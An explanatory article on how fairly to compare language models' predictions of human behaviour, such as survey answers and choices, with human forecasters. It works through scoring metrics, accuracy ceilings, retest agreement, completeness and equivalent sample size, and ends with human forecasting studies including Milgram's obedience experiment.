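# Can language models predict human behaviour as well as people can, and how to compare the two fairly

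## What is being compared

Large language models are computer programs that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Much of that text records what people think, want and do, and researchers now use the models to predict human behaviour, such as how someone will answer a survey question, which product a shopper will pick, or whether a message will change anyone's mind. The usual test measures how far the model's predictions are from what people actually did. A person predicting the same behaviour would also have made errors, and this test does not measure how large those would have been, so a large error is not necessarily a weakness of the model.

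In 2022 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked respondents to choose one of five answers to the statement "Vaccines are safe", from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Suppose one respondent, a 45-year-old man with four years of college, chose "agree". A stranger reads six facts about him (sex, age, education, family income, religion and party) and guesses his answer. A language model is given the same facts and also asked to guess his answer. The model is then asked to answer the question as if it were him. The man's answer, the stranger's guess, the model's guess and the model's answer in his place may all be the same word.

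| Output | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural record | the respondent | say what you think about vaccines |
| Human prediction | another person | say what the respondent answered |
| Model prediction | a language model | say what the respondent answered |
| Simulated answer | a language model | answer as if you were the respondent |

The behavioural record is the data on what people answered, chose or did. A prediction is a statement of what someone else will do or how a group's responses will divide. A person or a model can make one, and a person who does is a human predictor. Performance means doing the task oneself, as the respondent did. A model also performs when it answers in a respondent's place. Its answers in place of many respondents form a simulated sample, which many papers call a "silicon sample".

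Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, ran most of this exercise on 340 respondents to that survey. They began one prompt with "You are a 45 years old male" and asked for "your attitude". In another, they listed the same facts as a survey record and asked for the number that matched the respondent's attitude. The model was therefore asked to play the respondent in the first prompt and to predict the respondent's answer in the second, and Huang and Lee scored both as predictions against the recorded answers. They compared the results with those of a statistical model that used the same six facts. This is a useful control, but nobody guessed the 340 answers by hand, so the study doesn't show how well a person would have done.

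Papers in this literature often use "predict" and "simulate" interchangeably. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use simulated participants to test whether models can predict how groups of people respond to an experiment. The "simulations" in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) come from a prompt that gives the model an interview with a participant and asks it to predict that participant's survey responses. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) combines both tasks in a single instruction, which tells the model to predict a person's next message "as if you are that person".

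Some comparisons with people mix simulation and prediction. In a *Nature* paper on predicting the results of social science experiments, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 to simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments, calculated each experiment's result from the simulated answers, and compared those results with people's pooled forecasts. The people were predicting the results, while GPT-4 was answering as individual participants and the researchers derived a prediction from its answers. This is legitimate, but it compares two procedures, so the outcome depends on the prompt and the averaging as much as on the model.

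Asking a model to predict a person's answer can give different results from asking it to play that person, even though in both cases it has to rely on what it has learned about similar people. On a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive, the answer should be the same whether the model plays her, talks to her or answers a question about her. On questions of value, however, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that three of four recent models came closer to national survey results when asked to predict than when asked to role-play. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two were almost equally close. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which tested judgments of persuasive arguments, also found that agreement with human judgments differed depending on whether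 the model observed the person in the debate or played that person. The wording of the task is therefore part of what a study measures, and readers need to know which task the model had.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again.

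The model can pick the next token greedily or by sampling. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A setting called temperature, τ, allows choices between these two. The network produces a raw score uᵢ for each token i, and the token's probability is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. The share of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and close to zero the model is in effect making the greedy choice. Two studies that use the same model at different temperatures can therefore get simulated samples with quite different amounts of variety.

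As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a model that can predict text can also generate it, by sampling from its own predictions. This causes much of the confusion between answering a question and guessing somebody else's answer. These are plainly different activities for a person, but a language model does both by choosing tokens, and only the prompt differs.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and after that to produce responses that people rate as better. After these later stages, a chatbot's probabilities no longer simply reflect what people write. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) cites earlier findings that such models concentrate their probability on a few answer options, while real respondents' answers are more spread out.

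Researchers who want a model to simulate a person's answer usually include a persona, a description of that person, in the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts of 47 papers and found several forms. Some assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"). Others describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), so the model responds about the persona, which is close to making a prediction. Still others write the description as an interview, which the model continues as the interviewee.

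Giving a model a persona can greatly change the task. In an early example, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used garden path sentences, which are grammatical but trip most readers up. One such sentence is "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb and the old are the crew. Asking a model to classify the sentence tests its ability to judge grammar. Aher and colleagues instead gave the model a short report that a Ms. Olson had judged such a sentence, and had it fill in her verdict. A faithful simulation may well have her wrongly call the sentence ungrammatical. They could simulate as many participants as they liked by changing the title and surname.

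### One person, a group, or the effect of a treatment

The vaccine example involves predicting one person's answer. A pollster would rather know how the answers of all 340 respondents are distributed. An experimenter wants to know the treatment effect, so she splits participants at random, shows a message to only one half, and measures the difference between the two halves' average answers. Predictions of an individual's answer, a group's distribution and a treatment effect can each be accurate or inaccurate independently of the others.

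A predictor can be right about most individuals and wrong about the group, or the reverse. Among Huang and Lee's respondents, about 70% chose one of the two agreeing answers on vaccine safety, 26% took the neutral one, and 4% disagreed. With the answers sorted into those three classes, a predictor who says "agree" for everyone is right about 70% of the individuals but describes a population in which nobody is neutral or disagrees. If one of two people agrees and the other disagrees, a predictor who swaps them gets the group exactly right and both individuals wrong. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored eleven models at both levels and found that the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. A model can also predict effects well and distributions badly. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on purchases of instant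 noodles in Korea under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced the differences between promotions fairly well but missed the spread of the quantities people bought.

Published claims often don't specify what was being predicted, so "the model predicts survey answers" can refer to several different results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews studies that count how many known effects reappear in simulated data, studies that correlate effect sizes, and studies that check individual answers. Argyle and colleagues, who introduced simulated survey respondents, compared only aggregate patterns and explicitly set individual accuracy aside, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026).

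There are also several ways to get a group's distribution of answers from a model. Meister and colleagues compare reading the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answer options, having the model write out 30 answers in a row, and asking it what share of the group will give each answer, which yields a verbalised distribution. When they told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to flip the coin, its token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the stated bias, though it could state the bias and write a plausible run of flips. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses a fourth method, prompting the model repeatedly about individuals and adding up the answers. Only the verbalised distribution is a direct prediction about the group. It is also the easiest to match with a human task, and Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate the same shares.

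### The scores

Five people answer the vaccine question on the scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), and a predictor guesses each answer.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on record | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Guess | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of exact hits, which is 40% here (C and D). Mean error, short for mean absolute error, is the average size of the misses. The misses are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2 steps, so the mean error is 0.8 steps.

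Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the guesses rise and fall with the answers. Here it is about 0.67. It doesn't measure whether the guesses are the right size, which matters a good deal for treatment effects. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect.

Total variation distance compares two distributions of answers and ignores who gave which answer. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the two distributions, so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the table, both rows contain one 1 and two 2s, but the record also has one 3 and one 5, while the guesses have two 3s. The shares of 3s and 5s each differ by 0.2, so the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2.

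Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the answers lie on the scale. It is the smallest average distance the answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one guess in five has to move two steps, from 3 to 5, the distance is 0.4. If that guess were a 4 instead of a 3, the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.2, but the total variation distance would stay the same. Some papers divide the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale, so their figures are smaller.

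Log loss applies when a predictor gives probabilities instead of a single guess. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. In the textbook example, the model's loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word is "all", and about 2.5 if it is "that". Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which restates that loss as a number of options. A predictor that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words.

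### What the results are for

One use of language models is piloting. Before an expensive study, researchers run small trials to see which version of a message or policy is worth funding, and a model can screen many versions in an afternoon. They mainly need the model to rank treatment effects, so it should be compared with the forecasts they could have got from colleagues or a panel of lay people. Steve Bickley (2026), of the Queensland University of Technology, writing in *The Conversation*, sees value in using models for such pilots. He is warier of using them for polling and market research, where a synthetic sample may be mistaken for public opinion.

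Software developers also use simulated people to test AI agents. If an agent handles returns for an online shop, for example, they have a second model play the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that the agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real users and found the simulated ones too easy to serve. For this kind of test, the simulated sample has to resemble the behavioural record, with curt, confused and dissatisfied customers in roughly their real proportions, so skill at predicting the single most likely message is not enough.

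Other readers want to know how well AI systems understand people. For them, the useful comparison is between a model and a person who have the same information, answer the same question and are scored the same way. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models in this way on the task language models are trained to do, predicting the next token of a text. Even if a model did clearly better in such a comparison, that would not settle whether it understands people, because, as Bickley points out, a system can predict responses well without understanding what produces them.

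## Why predicting an action and taking it score differently

Suppose people choose between two options, A and B, and each person independently picks A with probability 0.7. A predictor who knows only this should guess "A" every time. That guess is correct for about 70% of the choices, and no other strategy does better.

Suppose people choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a model simulates them perfectly by answering with the same probabilities. The model and a particular person both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The model therefore matches 58% of people's choices on average, as would another person doing the task. Both miss the rest because their answers vary independently of the first person's, not because they are mistaken about people.

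If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the best single guess is right with probability max pᵢ, while a perfect simulator, which samples its answer from those probabilities, is right with probability Σpᵢ². Because no pᵢ is larger than max pᵢ, Σpᵢ² cannot exceed max pᵢ. The two are equal only if everyone picks the same option or if all the options that people ever pick are equally likely. On a survey question where 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of people pick the five answers, the best guess is right 40% of the time and a perfect simulator 28.5% of the time.

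A researcher can close this gap without retraining the model. If she samples three answers and takes the more common one, that answer will be A with probability 0.784, and accuracy rises from 58% to 61%. With 25 samples it is 69%. Always taking the model's most probable answer, known as greedy choice, gives 70% if the model's probabilities are right. Two papers can therefore report 58% and 70% for the same model because they select its answers differently.

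Human predictors often vary their guesses too. In probability matching, a person who has seen A come up 70% of the time guesses A about 70% of the time, and is right only 58% of the time. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) mentions two rival explanations. People may be looking for patterns in a random sequence, or following a mistaken intuition that they can override by thinking about it. In an experiment with red and green cards, some of them hidden, *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) found that participants' forecasts lay on average between pure matching and the optimal rule, under every payment scheme. A predictor who says "A" at random with probability q is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, so someone who says "A" 80% of the time is right 62% of the time.

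### Scoring probabilities and whole distributions

Predictors can also state a probability instead of naming an option. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. (Some papers add up the squared differences for both options, which doubles every figure here.) A predictor who says "70%" scores 0.09 when the choice is A and 0.49 when it is B, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Naming an option counts as stating a probability of 1 or 0, so the Brier score equals the share of wrong answers, which is 0.30 for the predictor who always says "A" and 0.42 for the perfect simulator.

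| Output | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" every time | 70% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.3 |
| a sampled answer | 58% | 0.42 | infinite | 0 over many answers |
| "70% will choose A" | 70% if turned into a guess | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 |

Log loss penalizes bare answers even more heavily. It is infinite if an outcome occurs that the predictor gave zero probability. If the researcher instead treats each answer as a prediction made with 99% confidence, always saying "A" gives an average loss of 1.39 and sampling an answer gives 1.94, compared with 0.61 for stating 70%. A predictor who has no idea and says "50%" gets a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. On both measures, that is better than a perfect simulator whose single answers are treated as certain or nearly certain.

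The ranking reverses when the target is the whole distribution. A large sample from the perfect simulator contains 70% A and 30% B, like the population, so its total variation distance is 0. The predictor who always says "A" describes a population in which nobody chooses B, so the distance is 0.3. The simulated sample needs to be large because, with 100 answers, the share of A has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator would often miss by several points, as would a second group of 100 people.

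Both probability scores split into a part that no predictor with the same information can remove and a part that depends on the predictor. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the split for the Brier score. If r is the true probability given the information and p is the stated one, the expected score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The cross term vanishes because the outcome's random departure from r averages zero, whatever p is. In our example, a predictor who says "60%" scores 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The sampled answer scores 0.42, of which 0.21 comes from the person's own variation and 0.21 from the simulator's. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives the same kind of split for log loss. The fixed part is the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.61 in our example. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the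 stated probabilities lie from the true ones, which is 0.02 for the predictor who says "60%". A better method can shrink only the second part, since shrinking the first requires better information.

### What the chooser has and the predictor lacks

A person who chooses A can't be wrong about it, because her choice is the record that predictions are scored against. Her choice depends partly on private information, such as an allergy or a bad experience with B last year, and she may also have been tired, hungry or in a hurry. A predictor with a few facts about her doesn't know these things. If the choice was close, there may also be no reason why she chose A over B.

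One set of answers can't show how much of the 0.7 comes from each source. The same record could result if every person picks A seven times in ten, or if 70% of people always pick A and the other 30% never do. In the second case, a predictor who knew each person's taste would always be right.

Asking people the same questions twice can distinguish these cases. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered 37 of 49 questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted each question's average answer from each person's answer. About 61% of the variance in the remaining deviations was stable across the two occasions, and 39% was noise. Only 6 percentage points of the stable part came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 55 came from how particular people answered particular questions, as when someone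 likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. In this dataset, then, a stranger's predictions are limited mainly by missing private information, and less by chance and passing states. The method cannot separate the last two, since both appear as a changed answer.

A predictor's accuracy ceiling depends on the information it has. Suppose people choose between A and B, and 60% of them pick A with probability 0.9 while the other 40% pick it with probability 0.4. Overall, A gets 0.54 + 0.16 = 70% of the choices, so a predictor who can't tell the two types apart has a ceiling of 70%. One who can tell them apart will predict A for the first type and B for the second, and will be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of the time. Knowing more about each person, such as whether they had skipped lunch, might raise the ceiling further.

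### A shortfall in three parts

In the simple case, where everyone picks A with probability 0.7, suppose that human predictors are right 62% of the time and a model is right 59% of the time. A paper that reports only the model's result will show a 41% error rate. That error has three different causes.

| Step | Loss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| perfect score (1.00) to ceiling (0.70) | 0.30 | what the information leaves open |
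| ceiling (0.70) to human predictor (0.62) | 0.08 | what people fail to get out of the information |
| human predictor (0.62) to model (0.59) | 0.03 | how far the model is behind people |

No predictor with the same information could avoid nearly three quarters of the model's shortfall. Another fifth is improvement that the information allows but that people don't achieve either. Only the last 3 points show the model doing worse than a person, and if it had scored 66%, it would have been 4 points ahead.

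The same 59% can also be a poor result. If the predictors are told which of the two types each person belongs to, the ceiling rises to 78%. If people then reach 74% and the model stays at 59%, its shortfall from 100% consists of 22 points above the ceiling, 4 points between the ceiling and people's score, and 15 points between people's score and its own. Those 15 points show that the model is clearly failing to use something that people use.

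The gap between the model and people depends on whether the table reports individual or pooled human predictions. If each person predicts "A" four times in five, independently of the others, a single predictor is right 62% of the time, but the majority of three is right 66% of the time. The model is 7 points behind that pooled prediction. Either comparison is fair if the paper makes clear which one it uses. With 340 choices, the number of respondents in Huang and Lee's study, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be luck.

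In real data, the researcher doesn't know the 0.70. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls for more research on how predictable people's responses in experiments are and how close models can come to that limit. Estimating all three parts requires an experiment with separate arms for people who perform the task, people who predict what they will do, and a model that makes the same predictions.

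### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

Retest agreement is the share of their own answers that people repeat when they take a survey again later. It compares two performances of the same task, both of which contain noise. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for the ceiling on a model's accuracy, reasoning that a model can hardly be expected to predict a person better than she predicts herself, but a person who retakes a survey is answering it again rather than predicting her answers.

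In the 0.7 example, a person who chooses twice, independently, agrees with herself 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. The perfect simulator scores 58% for the same reason. If we treat that 58% as the limit on accuracy, a predictor who always says "A" reaches 121% of the limit, because he is right 70% of the time. The model with 59% would reach 102%, though it is 11 points below the best possible accuracy.

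Retest agreement can also be far too high a target for a predictor, because people make their choices using private information that the predictor lacks. The following table compares three populations in which 70% of choices are A.

| Population | Retest agreement | Ceiling for a stranger | Ceiling for someone who knows each person's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 70% |
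| 60% pick A with probability 0.9, 40% with probability 0.4 | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A predictor who knows each person's own probabilities can always do at least as well as retest agreement, because the probability of the most likely answer (max pᵢ) is never below the probability that two independent answers match (Σpᵢ²). For a predictor who doesn't know those probabilities, retest agreement may be too low or too high an estimate of the best possible accuracy. Real repeated answers also aren't independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which raises agreement, while real changes of opinion between tests lower it.

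Studies often divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement, but a predictor that ignores the individual can also score highly on this measure. For one set of simulated people, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the retest benchmark. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this evaluation, the model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while a naive baseline that predicted the average answer of the other participants reached 92.6%. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports 72.8% accuracy for simulations built from both interviews and surveys, against 79.5% retest agreement. That result needs the same comparison with a baseline, and predicting the most common answer gets 59.3%.

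Retest agreement is still worth collecting, though it shouldn't serve as the 100% mark. It shows how stable the record is, and repeated answers let researchers estimate the stable share of the variation.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Correlations suffer from noise in a similar way, but here there is a standard remedy. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, usually its retest correlation. If the observed correlation between predictions and answers is r, and the two reliabilities are R₁ for the answers and R₂ for the predictions, Spearman's correction gives

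r corrected = r / √(R₁ × R₂).

The result estimates what the correlation would be if neither side contained noise. Without this correction, even a perfect predictor with no noise (R₂ = 1) cannot be expected to have a correlation above √R₁. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with anything else can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63.

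The population with two types shows why the correction uses a square root. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the choices is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.06 comes from the difference between the types, so the retest correlation is 0.06/0.21, or 0.29. A predictor who states each person's true probability, 0.9 or 0.4, correlates 0.53 with the choices, which is √0.29. This is the highest correlation anyone could achieve. It is well above the retest correlation because the stated probabilities have no sampling noise, while a second set of answers does. Dividing by √0.29 gives a corrected correlation of 1. A perfect simulator that samples an answer for each person correlates only 0.29 with the choices. Correcting for noise in both the simulator's answers and the people's choices raises this to 1 as well, so that correction also removes the penalty for sampling.

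In Ahn and colleagues' data, the deviations have a retest correlation of 0.61, so even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.78 and explain 61% of the variance. A person's own earlier answer explains 0.61², or about 37%, of the variance in the later one. The model explained 5.3%, about 9% of what was possible, so it falls far short even after allowing for noise.

The correction makes a smaller difference when participants' answers are more consistent. For survey items with ordered answers, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports a retest correlation of 0.76, and the correction raises the correlation between simulations and participants from 0.64 to 0.74. For yes/no items, the retest correlation is 0.88, and the correction raises the correlation with simulations from 0.76 to 0.82. Correcting only for the participants'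 noise would give 0.73 and 0.81, so variation between simulation runs had little effect on the results.

A corrected correlation estimates how well predictions would correlate with noise-free answers, which nobody observes. Someone predicting actual answers gets the uncorrected figure. The formula also assumes that the noise on the two occasions is unrelated. If people remember their first answers, the estimated reliability is too high and the correction too small. When everyone has the same probability of choosing A, the retest correlation is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. No predictor could tell such people apart, but if that probability is 70%, predicting A for everyone would still be right about 70% of the time.

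### Completeness

Economists met the same problem when they tried to judge theories of choice. A theory that predicts stock movements with 55% accuracy is a triumph, while one that gets 55% of planetary movements right is useless. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes the difference into account. Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan were the other two authors. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a theory delivers:

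completeness = (error of the baseline − error of the theory) / (error of the baseline − irreducible error).

The irreducible error is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated it with a lookup table. For each distinct input, the table predicts the average or most common response from one part of the data, and they tested these predictions on the rest. With enough responses to each input, no other rule based on those inputs can do much better.

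Their first test used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Predicting each lottery's expected value gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and treat losses differently from gains, reduced the error to 67.38. The lookup table had an error of 65.58, so the theory achieved 36.43 of a possible reduction of 38.23, a completeness of 95%. Most of the remaining error arose because students valued the same lottery differently, and a rule that makes one prediction per lottery cannot match all their answers.

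The result was the opposite for made-up coin flips. Online workers wrote down strings of eight flips that were meant to look random, and the theories had to predict the eighth from the first seven. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.25, the better of two theories gave 0.2492, and the lookup table gave 0.2441. The theory achieved only about 0.3% of the possible improvement when measured against perfect prediction, which makes it look worthless, but 14% when measured against the lookup table. That is still low, and it shows that people's made-up flips contain regularities that the theory misses.

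A third test used games in which two players each pick one of three actions. A theory of how players reason about each other was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% on another. The lookup table was also more accurate on the second set (34% wrong, against 41%), so completeness was nearly the same, at 68% and 67%. Completeness rose to 97% on games where one action was clearly best against a random opponent, which shows that it depends on which situations the experimenter includes.

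Completeness also depends on the inputs. In the coin-flip data, a table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured 59% of the achievable improvement, and one that used only flips four to seven captured 36%. A theory can be complete for the inputs it has and still miss much of what could be predicted from other inputs. Researchers should then look for more information, but if completeness is low, they should look for a better model.

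The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the 0.7 example, against a baseline of random guessing (50%), human predictors with 62% accuracy are 60% complete and the model with 59% is 45% complete. Always guessing the most common answer already reaches the ceiling, so using it as the baseline leaves no room for improvement and makes the measure undefined. With two types and a ceiling of 78%, a predictor with 74% accuracy is 86% complete against random guessing and 50% complete against the most common answer. For predictions about individuals, the most common answer is usually the fairer baseline because it requires no knowledge of the individual.

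The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several theories of risky choice are nearly complete, as is one that predicts average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But a theory with enough free parameters could score highly just because it can fit almost any pattern of behaviour, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness together with a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows instead of only the best-fitting one. Flexibility is less likely to inflate the score of a language model that researchers use without fitting it to the data, unless they try many prompts and report the best.

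A harder problem is that the lookup table needs many responses to every distinct input, as with 50 lotteries or 128 possible strings of seven flips. Survey respondents described by six facts rarely share all six, and no two interviews are alike. Researchers then have to estimate the ceiling by other means, and the answer can depend heavily on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tried several estimators on online comments that people had labelled by emotion. For the same classifier error, the estimated share of the ceiling reached ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. The paper's conclusion is a lower bound, that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. A single figure for "percentage of the ceiling" is somewhat suspect unless it comes with such a range.

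### How many observations a model is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, evaluate a language model without using the ceiling. They measure its equivalent sample size, which is the smallest number of observations of the behaviour in question that a researcher would have to collect for an ordinary statistical method, trained on them, to predict as well as the model. If e(N) is the method's expected error after training on N observations, the equivalent sample size is the smallest N for which e(N) is no larger than the model's error.

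In the 0.7 example, the obvious method is to observe N people and predict whatever most of them chose. With one observation, this method copies that person's choice and is right 58% of the time. With three it is right 61% of the time, and with five, 63%. The model with 59% is therefore equivalent to three observations, and the human predictor with 62% to five. A predictor that always says A has an infinite equivalent sample size, because a method that learns from a finite sample always has some chance of picking B.

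Gao and colleagues applied the measure to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They described each respondent to GPT-4 in a persona that included age, occupation, education, health and religion, then asked whether that person owned a home, drank or smoked, and how much they earned an hour. Leakage is unlikely because the model's training data ended in April 2023 and the survey data came out in October 2024. For comparison, they trained two standard methods on samples of increasing size: a penalised regression, which keeps only the most useful variables, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

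| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Worth at least, against regression | Worth at least, against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared error) | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The figures are lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true values may be higher. To find each bound, Gao and colleagues start with the smallest training sample and test whether GPT-4 is significantly better than the method. If it is, they try a larger sample, and they stop at the first size where GPT-4 is no longer significantly better.

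GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership and smoking, but an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the question was. On home ownership, GPT-4 was worth hundreds of observations, while on smoking it had no demonstrable advantage over a method that had seen a single person. The arithmetic of the 0.7 example helps explain the difference. A method that has seen one person predicts that person's answer for everybody. If a share s of people smoke, this method is wrong with probability 2s(1 − s), which is only 23% when s = 0.13, for example.

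These numbers describe an older model, GPT-4, and depend on the comparison method and the prompt. The prompt began "Here is your persona", so GPT-4 answered as the respondent, and Gao and colleagues scored its answers as predictions. Asking it directly to predict the respondent's answers might have given different numbers. Any model would also look valuable next to a weak comparison method, so Gao and colleagues recommend using methods well suited to the problem.

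The equivalent sample size is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the ceiling. The uncertainty that the information leaves adds the same amount to the language model's error as to the trained method's, so it cancels out when they are compared. It also cancels out when people and a model predict the same choices from the same information, so a researcher can measure the 3-point gap between people's 62% and the model's 59% without knowing that the limit is 70%. But the people must be predicting the choices too. If the researcher uses people who only do the task, their score will be 58%, and the model will seem to have beaten them.

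## How well people predict people

The last section's example used an invented figure of 62% for the human predictor's accuracy. Researchers measure how well real people predict one another by asking some people to forecast what others will do in a situation, then observing what those others do. The forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the truth in one experiment and off by more than 60 in another, so matching human accuracy can be a high standard or a very low one.

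### The obedience forecasts

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported the best-known failure of prediction. He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, engineers and labourers, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other man was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, and ended the session if he still refused.

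Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300.

Milgram had also described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of varied ages and occupations would behave. They predicted that between 0 and 3 of the 100 would reach the last switch, with a mean of 1.2. Most of the colleagues he asked informally thought that few if any participants would go past 240 volts, the last switch marked "Very Strong Shock", but all 40 did.

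The 65% figure comes from 40 participants, so its standard error is about 7.5 points. The closest forecast was 62 points away, which luck can't explain. The seniors were a small, uniform group predicting for Americans in general, while the participants were men who had answered an advertisement or a letter. Those differences could matter a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. A model that predicted 30% would have been wrong by 35 points and still closer than every human forecast.

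### Predicting oneself and predicting others

People do much better on more familiar behaviour, provided they are predicting someone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared what people predicted for themselves, what they predicted for their peers, and what people then did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these results:

| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
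|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The students were too optimistic about their peers, with predictions 3 to 13 points too high, and even more so about themselves, with predictions 23 to 40 points too high.

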